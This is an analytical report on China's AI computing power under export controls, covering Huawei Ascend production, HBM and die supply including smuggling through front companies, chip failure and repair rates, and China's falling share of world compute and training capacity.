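How much Huawei had left depends heavily on the assumption that it got 80% of the stockpile. At 70%, it had enough left for about 150,000 chips, and at 90%, for about 410,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026 under either assumption.

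The table has 430,000 910Cs because Epoch AI thinks smuggled HBM covered part of Huawei's 2025 production and left enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 chips. Epoch inferred the amount of smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, which it converted to memory at $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. The price may be too low, since HBM on China's grey market typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to a September 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard. At $45 a gigabyte, the same revenue would have bought a third as much memory, and smuggling would account for about 77,000 chips over the two years instead of 230,000.

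Many of the processor dies are also foreign. After American rules barred TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, front companies kept ordering them. Epoch AI estimates that orders through the Chinese firm Sophgo came to about $500 million of wafers. Reverse engineers later matched dies made for Sophgo to those in Huawei's 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities, and says it has complied with the rules. Blablová and Rahman estimate that TSMC shipped over 2 million dies to Huawei's front companies in total, while McGuire estimates nearly 3 million.

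Those dies could account for every 910B and 910C in ChinaTalk's count if none were lost in packaging. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs contain 1.9 million dies. The 430,000 910Cs of 2026 need another 860,000, for a total of 2.76 million. If a fifth were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed about 3.5 million. In that case, if all these figures are right, SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, must have made some of them. Huawei's TSMC dies are probably running out at about the same time as its foreign memory.

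Foreign suppliers can't cut off the computing power of finished Ascends, even though the chips contain foreign parts. But those parts make Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make alone.

### Memory after the stockpile

HBM is hard to make because one faulty layer or connection can ruin the whole stack. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) puts CXMT's share of global DRAM revenue at 9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. CXMT raised 66.6 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in July, so it has money for new factories.

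HBM is going much less well. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from late October 2026, says only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, against around 70% at SK Hynix. At 25%, CXMT has to start nearly three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to get the same number of working parts. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, but in tests its HBM3E performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. It had also sent customers a second version with changes meant to raise the yield.

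A month later, Downing (2026) reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping memory under its own brand names without saying who made it. The maker could be CXMT, XMC, a foreign company whose products are smuggled to Huawei, or several of these.

Downing's finding makes Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 look optimistic. Each chip needs four HBM stacks, so Chinese factories would have had to deliver nearly a million working stacks in time for Huawei to package them. Xu also said in September that 950DT systems were still in testing and that large-scale supply would start at the end of the year or early in 2027. If Huawei finishes no 950DTs in 2026, its output for the year falls to 1.18 million chips, or about 710,000 H100e, which is 3% of Nvidia's.

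The shortage has already raised prices. According to The Standard, Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Over the year, the 950PR rose from about 60,000 to more than 80,000 yuan, and the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. The 950DT and 950PR use the same compute die, so most of the 170,000-yuan difference between them probably comes from the memory and its scarcity. Per H100e, a 950DT costs about 495,000 yuan and a 910C about 143,000.

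These prices weaken one of the better arguments for the 950DT, its memory bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the chip matched a $40,000 B300 on that measure. At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the new price is roughly $37,500, which gives the 950DT only about half the B300's bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese buyer who can't legally get a B300 may pay it anyway, but a government replacing lost Nvidia chips with 950DTs would have to spend nearly twice what Epoch AI's figure implied.

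### Chip factories and software

Memory is the tightest limit for now, but Chinese factories also struggle to make the processors. Blablová and Rahman cite reported yields below 50% at SMIC for 7-nanometre chips, against 90% at TSMC. Dutch and American controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints the finest details in several passes, which is slower and more error-prone.

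The 950 seems to be a response to this. McGuire noticed that Huawei's 2026 chips are less powerful than the 910C, and took it as a sign that Chinese factories can't make powerful chips in large numbers. Epoch AI reports that the 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the fraction of dies without one shrinks exponentially as the dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a 70% yield. With the same density of defects,

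0.70^(400 ÷ 137) ≈ 35% and 0.70^(665 ÷ 137) ≈ 18%.

Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard wafer of about 70,700 square millimetres would yield 62 working dies of the smaller size or 19 of the larger. An Ascend 950 die does about two-thirds as much arithmetic as a 910C die, so a wafer of the smaller dies would provide about 16 H100e, against 7 for a wafer of the larger ones. The 70% figure is only an example, and chipmakers can often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest, so the real difference is probably smaller, but it would still be a good reason to make a weaker chip.

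The Ascends' software is also weaker. Developers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, which Nvidia has refined for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger. Blablová and Rahman report in 2025 that developers found it poorly documented and prone to frequent crashes. Huawei sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to help move their code to CANN.

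The 950 should make this easier. Earlier Ascends apply one instruction to a whole block of data, which is efficient but a poor fit for software written for Nvidia's chips. The 950 can also run many small threads in parallel, as CUDA programs do. Huawei also promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025, so that outside developers could fix problems themselves. A cutoff would probably speed up the improvement, because Chinese laboratories cut off from Nvidia's chips would have to put their best engineers on Ascend.

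### Inference and training

Domestic chips can already take over much of China's inference, but their supply is limited. DeepSeek runs part of its V4 service on them, and a chip that fails while answering requests affects only the users it was serving. Huawei says that China now uses around 500 trillion inference tokens a day. Cunningham estimates that one Ascend can process 194 to 300 million V4-Pro tokens a day. At that rate, using V4-Pro for all of China's inference would take 1.7 to 2.6 million chips, more than Huawei will make in 2026. Many of those tokens probably go through much smaller models, so the number of chips needed should be lower. But Huawei admits that it can't meet Chinese demand, and it supplies only small volumes abroad. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) did report plans to rent out 950s to customers worldwide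 from 30 November.

Immature software is a much bigger problem for training than for inference, because a crash or a slow link during training can hold up thousands of chips at once. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The attempt came before the 950 series went on sale, so it is weak evidence about the newer chips.

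Too little raw computing power was probably not the reason. Take 5,000 of the older 910Bs, at about 0.34 H100e each. On paper they could repeat the 2.788-million-hour run behind DeepSeek's V3 in

2,788,000 ÷ (5,000 × 0.34) ≈ 1,640 hours, or 68 days.

DeepSeek could presumably have obtained that many chips. Getting them to run together for two months without failing is the harder part.

Chinese developers have reportedly trained models successfully on domestic chips, but at a smaller scale than frontier projects. iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on domestic hardware, and its reasoning model Spark X1 followed a year later. Huawei has also trained its own language models on Ascends, but Blablová and Rahman note that its disclosed runs used only several thousand chips, when frontier projects used up to hundreds of thousands.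 They also examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. Claims of wholly domestic training may cover only the final run, not earlier experiments on Nvidia chips.

Huawei hopes that the 950DT will change this. Xu called its training tests "pretty good" and expects many Chinese developers to train on it from 2027. He has an interest in saying so, and no independent test has confirmed the results. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use 160,000 950DTs, which would provide about 81,000 H100e and cost about 40 billion yuan ($6 billion) at the September price. The order would take half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, so DeepSeek probably won't have them all running until well into 2027.

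Huawei compensates for weak individual chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD is meant to link up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips closely enough to work as one computer, while Nvidia's Blackwell systems link 72 chips. Huawei says that in clusters of 100,000 chips with conventional servers, communication takes more than 40% of training time. In its own simulation, building such a cluster from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips let it use 2.75 times as much of its computing power.

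But Huawei's 8,192 chips can't all exchange data at full speed at once, as Nvidia's 72 can. According to Epoch AI, the SuperPoD connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 and eight pods in the full system. Data moving between distant chips has to pass through shared links that can become congested. Developers therefore have to arrange a model so that the chips that exchange the most data are close together, which takes more work in software. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the full system handles this traffic. The version it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 accelerators, equivalent to one pod, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei now says it is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards. If these are all 950DTs, that cluster alone would use four-fifths of Epoch AI's estimate for the year.

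Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. A state that lost access to foreign chips could go further and move as much inference as possible to domestic accelerators, to free its remaining Nvidia chips for training.

### Cambricon, T-Head and Kunlunxin

The other Chinese designers add perhaps a quarter to Huawei's output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, so Huawei's 880,000 H100e would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million.

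Cambricon is the strongest of the rest. Its current flagship, the Siyuan 590, scores about half as much as Huawei's 950. The successor, tentatively called the 690, had not formally launched by September, but its price is already 20% to 30% higher than two months before. Alibaba's T-Head has delivered many chips, but by ChinaTalk's figures they average only 0.15 H100e each, about the same as an H20. Baidu's Kunlunxin is smaller, and like T-Head's, its parent company can use its chips in its own cloud.

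One domestic chipmaker can't easily make up for a shortage at another, because most of them need HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as its rivals grow. ByteDance buys domestic chips mainly from Huawei, Cambricon and the smaller designer Iluvatar CoreX, in that order. One source told Reuters that Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its shipments to ByteDance for the year, to 100,000 chips, partly by handing over some it had meant to use itself.

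### Will the gap with Nvidia last?

Epoch AI and McGuire both expect Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia. In McGuire's most generous scenario, Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and its computing power still falls from about 4% of Nvidia's to 2%. McGuire argues for keeping the export controls, which gives him a reason to emphasise Huawei's weakness, but Epoch AI's more detailed model gives similar results. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100s a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

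The 2028 estimate depends on CXMT devoting 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of that year, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis, the source of both figures, expects HBM to take 20% of CXMT's wafers in 2028. Morgan Stanley separately estimates that CXMT could process 500,000 wafers a month by then, and 20% of that would be 100,000 wafers for HBM. The volume therefore seems plausible, although the number of usable stacks will depend on how much CXMT improves its yields.

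Huawei would remain behind Nvidia even with far more memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's Chinese-made supply in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times because Nvidia's processors improve faster. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

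In September 2026, after both forecasts, Huawei moved the planned release of the Ascend 960DT from the end of 2027 to the first quarter. If Huawei keeps to this date, it will have a chip with the arithmetic speed of an H200 and twice its memory bandwidth about three quarters earlier than McGuire expected. Epoch AI forecast that Nvidia's best chip would be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 4-bit arithmetic in 2027, based on 35 PFLOPS for Nvidia's Rubin and 2 for the 950. Rubin would be about 9 times as fast as the 960DT, which has 4 PFLOPS, and a little over 4 times as fast as the 960PR, which has 8 and is due in the third quarter.

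The dates are open to doubt because Huawei expects large-scale supply of the 950DT to start only around the turn of the year, so its successor would arrive almost immediately afterwards. Huawei has also changed the planned specifications of the Ascend 970, due in 2028. Xu's 2025 roadmap listed 4 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and 8 in 4-bit, while the new roadmap lists 3.6 and 14, so Huawei is improving the chip mainly for inference.

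If memory is the limit, a faster chip doesn't increase the total computing power Huawei can produce. The 960DT has twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT but also twice the memory, so a given amount of HBM supports the same total computing power in either chip. The 960DT provides less computing power per gigabyte of HBM than the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, on which Epoch AI based its estimate.

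The 960PR looks more promising. It has 192 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 2.4 terabytes a second. That is exactly the same bandwidth per gigabyte as the 950PR, which suggests that Huawei will use the cheaper memory again. Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 leaves out chips like this because it saw no sign in the earlier roadmap that Huawei would keep making them. Each 960PR would add about one H100e, so a million of them in 2028 would double Epoch AI's figure to around 2% of Nvidia's output, if SMIC could make the dies.

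Beyond 2030, Huawei plans to rely on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of processor circuitry to fit more transistors into the same area. The first Ascend to use it is due in 2030, after several years of practice on phone chips. Heat and defects make stacking much harder for a large AI chip than for a phone chip. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser chips from 2028.

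Xu says that Ascend has already passed Nvidia in the Chinese market, according to Huawei's data. Analysts who forecast that domestic firms will supply most of that market may well be right too, but market share measures how sales in China are split between suppliers, not how much computing power China gets. If domestic firms make 1.1 million H100e in 2026 and the only legal Nvidia imports are the 40,000 H200s that seem to have arrived, domestic firms will have 96% of the market, even though their total output is less than 5% of Nvidia's. If Nvidia had delivered all 880,000 chips that Washington approved, the domestic share would have been about 56%, but China would have received nearly twice as much new computing power.

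## How long can a state live off the chips it already has?

Chinese factories add computing power slowly, so for years after an embargo China would depend mostly on the chips it already had. Some of those chips would break, and Nvidia would not replace them. The rest would make up a shrinking share of the world's growing total, and this effect is much larger than the losses from breakage.

### Interruptions and dead chips

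Most published failure figures come from large training runs, in which one fault can halt thousands of chips. The best-known case is Meta's training of Llama 3 405B in 2024, cited in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the same rate as an illustration. If every interruption had meant a dead chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of 17% a year.

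But most interruptions don't permanently break a chip. 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* gives Meta's breakdown of 419 interruptions, of which 148 came from faults in the chips or the links between them and 72 from the chips' high-bandwidth memory. Only three of the 419 needed significant manual work, but more than three chips may have failed permanently, because an automated system can move the job to a spare server and leave the broken one for a technician.

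Nvidia's error codes indicate how to clear a fault. According to Lablup, a memory error that the chip has contained needs only a restart of the program. A faulty link between chips needs a reset of the chip, and if a chip has dropped off the server's internal connections, the server needs a reboot. If none of these works, somebody has to repair or replace the hardware.

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) calls a failure "hardware-operable" if training can resume on the same chips without a reset, repair or replacement. It cites data in which restarting training was enough after 22.7% of failures across 19 large ByteDance jobs, and after 73% in a study of 256 chips. Resets and reboots clear some of the remaining failures, so not all of them mean the hardware is dead.

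*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring damage. It covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days on Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois. The A100s logged 8,863 errors in the unit that manages memory addresses, but a bug in a user's program can cause these. They had only 34 memory errors that the chip could not correct, and ten cases of a chip dropping off the server's internal connection. The H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors in a much shorter time, but worked around 92% of them, for example by substituting a spare row of memory.

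The longest record comes from Titan, an older American supercomputer. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistics paper, analyses 19,319 of Titan's chips over nearly seven years. The first failure was a lost connection for 1,127 chips and a serious memory error for 3,093, or 22% in total. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that both kinds of error can lead to a chip's replacement. A total of 22% over seven years is about 3.5% a year, and the true rate was probably higher because some chips served for only part of that time.

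| Chips and period | What the count includes | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 504 B200s, 55 days (Lablup) | All 17 recorded failures | 22 |
| 16,384 H100s, 54 days (Llama 3) | All unexpected interruptions | 17 |
| 16,384 H100s, 54 days (Llama 3) | Chip and memory faults | 9 |
| 608 H100s, 146 days (Cui and colleagues) | Uncorrectable memory errors | 10 |
| 448 A100s, 895 days (Cui and colleagues) | Uncorrectable memory errors and lost connections | 4 |
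| 19,319 older chips, nearly 7 years (*SSH-Net*) | First serious memory error or lost connection | at least 3.5 |

None of these rows covers only dead chips. Without any repair, losing 5% of chips a year seems a reasonable guess, and 10% seems pessimistic but possible for chips that run under heavy load around the clock.

### How fast the stock shrinks

If a fraction *f* of the chips dies each year, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*. After three years that is

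0.95³ ≈ 86% at 5% a year, and 0.90³ ≈ 73% at 10% a year.

China holds about 955,000 H100e of foreign chips at home, counting the H200s that have arrived. It would have about 820,000 left in the first case and 700,000 in the second. The formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, which may be too optimistic. If the loss were 5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 20% in the third, 68% of the chips would survive three years.

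Repair reduces the loss in proportion. If technicians revive a share *r* of the broken chips, the annual loss falls to *f*(1 − *r*).

| Chips that break each year | Share repaired | Working after 3 years | Working after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 86% | 77% |
| 5% | half | 93% | 88% |
| 10% | none | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | half | 86% | 77% |
| 20% | none | 51% | 33% |
| 20% | half | 73% | 59% |

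Chinese firms already repair Nvidia chips commercially. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, July 2025), a Reuters report, cites two repair companies that estimated around a dozen firms offered the service. They mostly fix H100s, but also A100s. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace either chip in China. One of the two companies repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, has a test room with space for 256 servers, and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. The other can repair up to 200 a month and charges about a tenth of the chip's original price. The work includes replacing fans and broken parts and repairing circuit boards and memory faults.

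The dozen firms would repair about 50,000 chips a year if they averaged 350 a month, the mean of the two that talked to Reuters. China has roughly 2.4 million Nvidia chips at home, based on ChinaTalk's count of legal purchases and Epoch AI's count of smuggled ones. At a 5% failure rate, about 120,000 would break each year, so the firms could repair around 40% of them. This estimate is probably too high, since the two firms may be among the larger ones. But one of them only began working on AI chips in late 2024, and the other switched from renting chips out to repairing them in 2025, so the industry can evidently grow quickly. Data-centre operators also do some repairs themselves.

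Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair. If that is the average and the failure rate is constant, 18% to 39% of chips would need repair each year, far more than the supercomputer records suggest. People who repair chips see the worst cases, but they also see chips that have run day and night for years in Chinese data centres. The table includes 20% rows in case they are right.

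Failed chips also leave gaps in working servers. An H100 server usually holds eight chips. If 86% of chips survive and failures are random, only 0.86⁸ ≈ 30% of servers still have all eight. If 73% survive, only 8% do. Technicians can refill most of the servers by moving good chips out of damaged ones, but the state needs the staff and records to do this on a large scale.

The same machines tend to fail repeatedly. Lablup found that three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a training job. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese phone maker vivo, describes a cluster of thousands of chips whose engineers cut the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by working on recurring faults. They also found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so they excluded them from large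 runs. Such machines are the obvious ones to strip for parts.

Running chips cooler or less heavily should also make them last longer, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Titan's chips survived less often at the top of each cabinet than at the bottom, probably because the air was warmer at the top. Delta's A100s, which had the lowest rate of the modern chips in the table, were busy only 51% of the time. If wear depended only on hours of work, running chips half the time would roughly halve annual losses, but the state would give up half its computing power now to have a few more chips later. That makes sense only for a reserve that the state expects to need more in a future crisis.

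### What the supplier's support is worth

The software already installed keeps working after a cutoff. Anyone can download Nvidia's drivers, the programs that let a computer's operating system control the chip, so Chinese engineers can keep the current versions and probably get later ones through other countries. Chinese buyers have paid for hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips that come without approved support, though an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without such support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how easily engineers outside Nvidia can fix problems in large clusters.

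Firmware, the code that runs on the chip itself, is harder to do without. Nvidia signs it cryptographically, so nobody else can write a working replacement. Delta is an example of how much low-level fixes can help. Its A100s have a small onboard processor that takes over some of the driver's work, and this processor was a major source of failed jobs. When it hung, operators had to reset the chip or reboot the server. The H100s had only three such errors, which Cui and colleagues attribute partly to driver improvements. Without those improvements, operators would have had to keep rebooting or turn the feature off, as Amazon's cloud division recommends for stability.

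Missing security fixes are a growing problem for the same reason. When Nvidia publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the vulnerability it fixes, then look for systems that never received it. The risk is lower for an isolated military server than for a public service where strangers run their own programs.

Running new types of model depends only partly on Nvidia, because open-source developers write much of the software. LMSYS, for example, more than doubled the H20's output on DeepSeek's V4-Pro by improving this software. But software cannot add hardware features that a chip lacks, such as the fast 4-bit arithmetic of newer generations. Nvidia also eventually stops supporting old chips in new versions of its own software. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, no longer supports the V100, a 2017 chip. On the same schedule, new versions would drop the A100 around 2028, even without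 an embargo.

Replacement parts matter most for large clusters, where something is always broken. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a server's network card and a switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first job failure within half an hour. Cables are easy to replace, and Chinese companies make many of the optical parts, but servers are harder to replace. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month and that many failures needed the vendor's repair. At those rates, if local engineers could not fix a quarter of all failures, the operator would lose roughly 6% to 15% of its machines a year.

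Even with vendor support, repairs take time. *SIGMA* (2025) found that server repair time on a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators depended mainly on outside servicing schedules. Operators therefore keep spares. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use, and Cui and colleagues calculate that a large job needs about 5% spare capacity to be available 99.9% of the time. Repaired machines normally refill a 5% reserve. If none returned and 5% of the chips failed each year, the reserve would last about a year, and then the cluster would have to shrink.

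### The H20 ban of 2025

The American ban on H20 sales to China from April to July 2025 offers some evidence of how firms use a stockpile when supply is interrupted.

Chinese firms had bought heavily before the ban. According to Epoch AI, analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024. The total had reached about 1.5 million by April 2025, so monthly deliveries in early 2025 were roughly 50% above the 2024 average. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that spring quarter, or about 400,000 chips at Epoch AI's average price of $11,400. The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, or about 1.4 million chips. The ban took effect before most of those could ship. Some of the buying was ordinary demand, since DeepSeek's models had become very popular that winter.

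In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had a strong stockpile of chips, enough to train several more generations of its models. He said Tencent would use better software to get more inference out of its chips, and could also use other chips. In August he repeated that it had enough chips for training. Baidu, which has its own chip unit, put more weight on its software and on domestic chips. Executives have a reason to reassure investors, so these statements are weak evidence that neither company was short of chips.

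Tencent's capital expenditure fell from 27.5 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025 to 19.1 billion in the second and 13 billion in the third. In November it said the year's total would be below its earlier guidance because of chip availability. Alibaba's capital expenditure, however, rose from about 25 billion yuan in the first quarter to 39 billion in the second. These totals also include buildings and domestic chips, so they are only a rough measure of access to Nvidia chips.

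Chinese laboratories kept publishing models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 in late April and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in July. These releases are weak evidence about the H20 supply, because developers do much of the computation for a model months before its release and prefer other chips for training. A shortage of H20s would first affect inference, through slow service or limits on use. The Information did report in June that a lack of Nvidia chips in China could slow the adoption of DeepSeek's next model.

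Three months of missed deliveries at the early-2025 pace would have been about 420,000 H20s. That is more than a quarter of all the H20s China had, but only about 63,000 H100e, or less than 4% of the computing power ChinaTalk later counted inside the country. A stock losing 10% a year would shrink by about 2.6% over the same three months. The ban was far too short to test how long chips last or whether a state can maintain them without outside help. Smugglers and foreign data centres also kept supplying computing power, and firms could hope that sales would resume.

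The interruption did not really end in July either, because Beijing discouraged purchases from August and Nvidia sold hardly any H20s to China for the rest of the year. Tencent's lower spending in the autumn may therefore reflect American policy, Chinese policy or both. Still, judging from the ban, the biggest firms probably had at least several months of supplies in hand, but we can infer much less about universities and start-ups.

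### A frozen stock in a growing world

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026. At that rate, Nvidia would ship about as much computing power every month as China has at home in total, roughly 1.86 million H100e.

Epoch AI found 2.6-fold growth for the latest year. At that rate, a world total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would grow to 52 million by the end of 2026, 135 million by the end of 2027 and about 350 million by the end of 2028.

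| China's share of world computing power, by year-end | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen stock, no chips break | 9.3% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Frozen stock, 10% break each year | 9.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Frozen stock, none break, world adds 32 million H100e every year | 9.3% | 3.6% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| China adds 1.1 million domestic H100e every year, none break | 9.3% | 5.7% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

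The starting point is uncertain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a total just above 15 million in January 2026, and if that is closer to the truth, all of these shares are about a third higher. The growth rate is a bigger uncertainty. Growth in quarterly additions has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though not statistically significant ones. Even if annual additions stopped growing after 2026, China's share would fall by more than four-fifths in three years (third row of the table).

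A state's largest single site also falls behind if it stops growing. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a site that matched the largest and then received no more chips would have an eighth as much computing power as the largest after 21 months.

Repair makes little difference to this decline. If China could fix every broken chip in the second row for three years, its share at the end of 2028 would be about 0.5% instead of 0.4%. New domestic accelerators help more, even at the 2026 rate of production, because they add to the stock instead of only preserving it.

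## How far would a state fall behind in training new models?

A state with a shrinking share of the world's computing power can still train very large models. As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate was that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a large run might average 35% of that. On 100,000 H100e, a run of the same size would need

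100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 ≈ 3.46 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and
5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 14.4 million seconds, or 167 days.

The 35% share of peak speed is an assumption. At 25%, the run would take 234 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic at the same share of peak speed would halve the time. The 100,000 H100e is about 5% of what China would keep at home if it lost all its rented chips.

Chinese developers have used far less. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which the same 100,000 H100e could do in about three days. This estimate matches a standard rule of thumb, which multiplies the active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. DeepSeek's researchers report 33 trillion tokens in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so

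6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴.

The match suggests that the estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

### Why one run is a poor measure

Developers use much of their computing power for experiments and models they never release. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this work took up most of OpenAI's research computing in the previous year, and that the final training runs of released models took up only a minority. A laboratory with enough computing power for the final run but not the experiments has to guess which design will work, or copy one.

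Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good attempts at tasks, adds to the computing a new model needs. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics, coding and agent work, and put each through its own reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the paper on its next model, reports no new post-training algorithm. DeepSeek improved the results by generating more data and tasks and letting the model make more attempts. xAI said it used about as much computing for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining.

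Laboratories also compete for the same chips. The H800s and smuggled chips best suited to training come to about 570,000 H100e. If five laboratories shared them equally, used none for inference and devoted 30% of their computing to final runs, each would have about 34,000 H100e for its final run. A run of Grok 4's size would then take about 490 days. A government could merge the five laboratories and finish in about 100 days, but it would then rely on one team's ideas instead of five teams' ideas.

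A large run needs most of its chips in one place or joined by very fast links. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus site had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell chips, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. That is about 275,000 H100e, enough for a run of Grok 4's size in 61 days. China has little to match it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2. At that ratio, Horinger would hold 100,000 H100e only if Colossus 2 held 1.4 million. Horinger also uses Ascend chips, on which DeepSeek failed to complete a training run.

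The largest runs are also growing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites an estimate that their computation grew four- to fivefold a year. If that pace has held since Grok 4, the largest runs of December 2026 need seven to ten times as many operations as Grok 4 did. China's best chips, which total 570,000 H100e, would take seven to nine months to complete one, even if they ran nothing else.

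### From computing power to capability

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error was roughly proportional to its training computation raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cut the error by about 11%. Later researchers changed the details, including how much text a model of a given size should see, but they also found diminishing returns. By the 2020 estimate, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power would have an error about 12% higher. How much that matters depends on the task, because a small difference in prediction error can decide whether a model solves a hard problem.

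Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given result. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed had halved about every eight months since 2012, so methods became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times.

Epoch AI's more recent figures give a similar picture for individual models:

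| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

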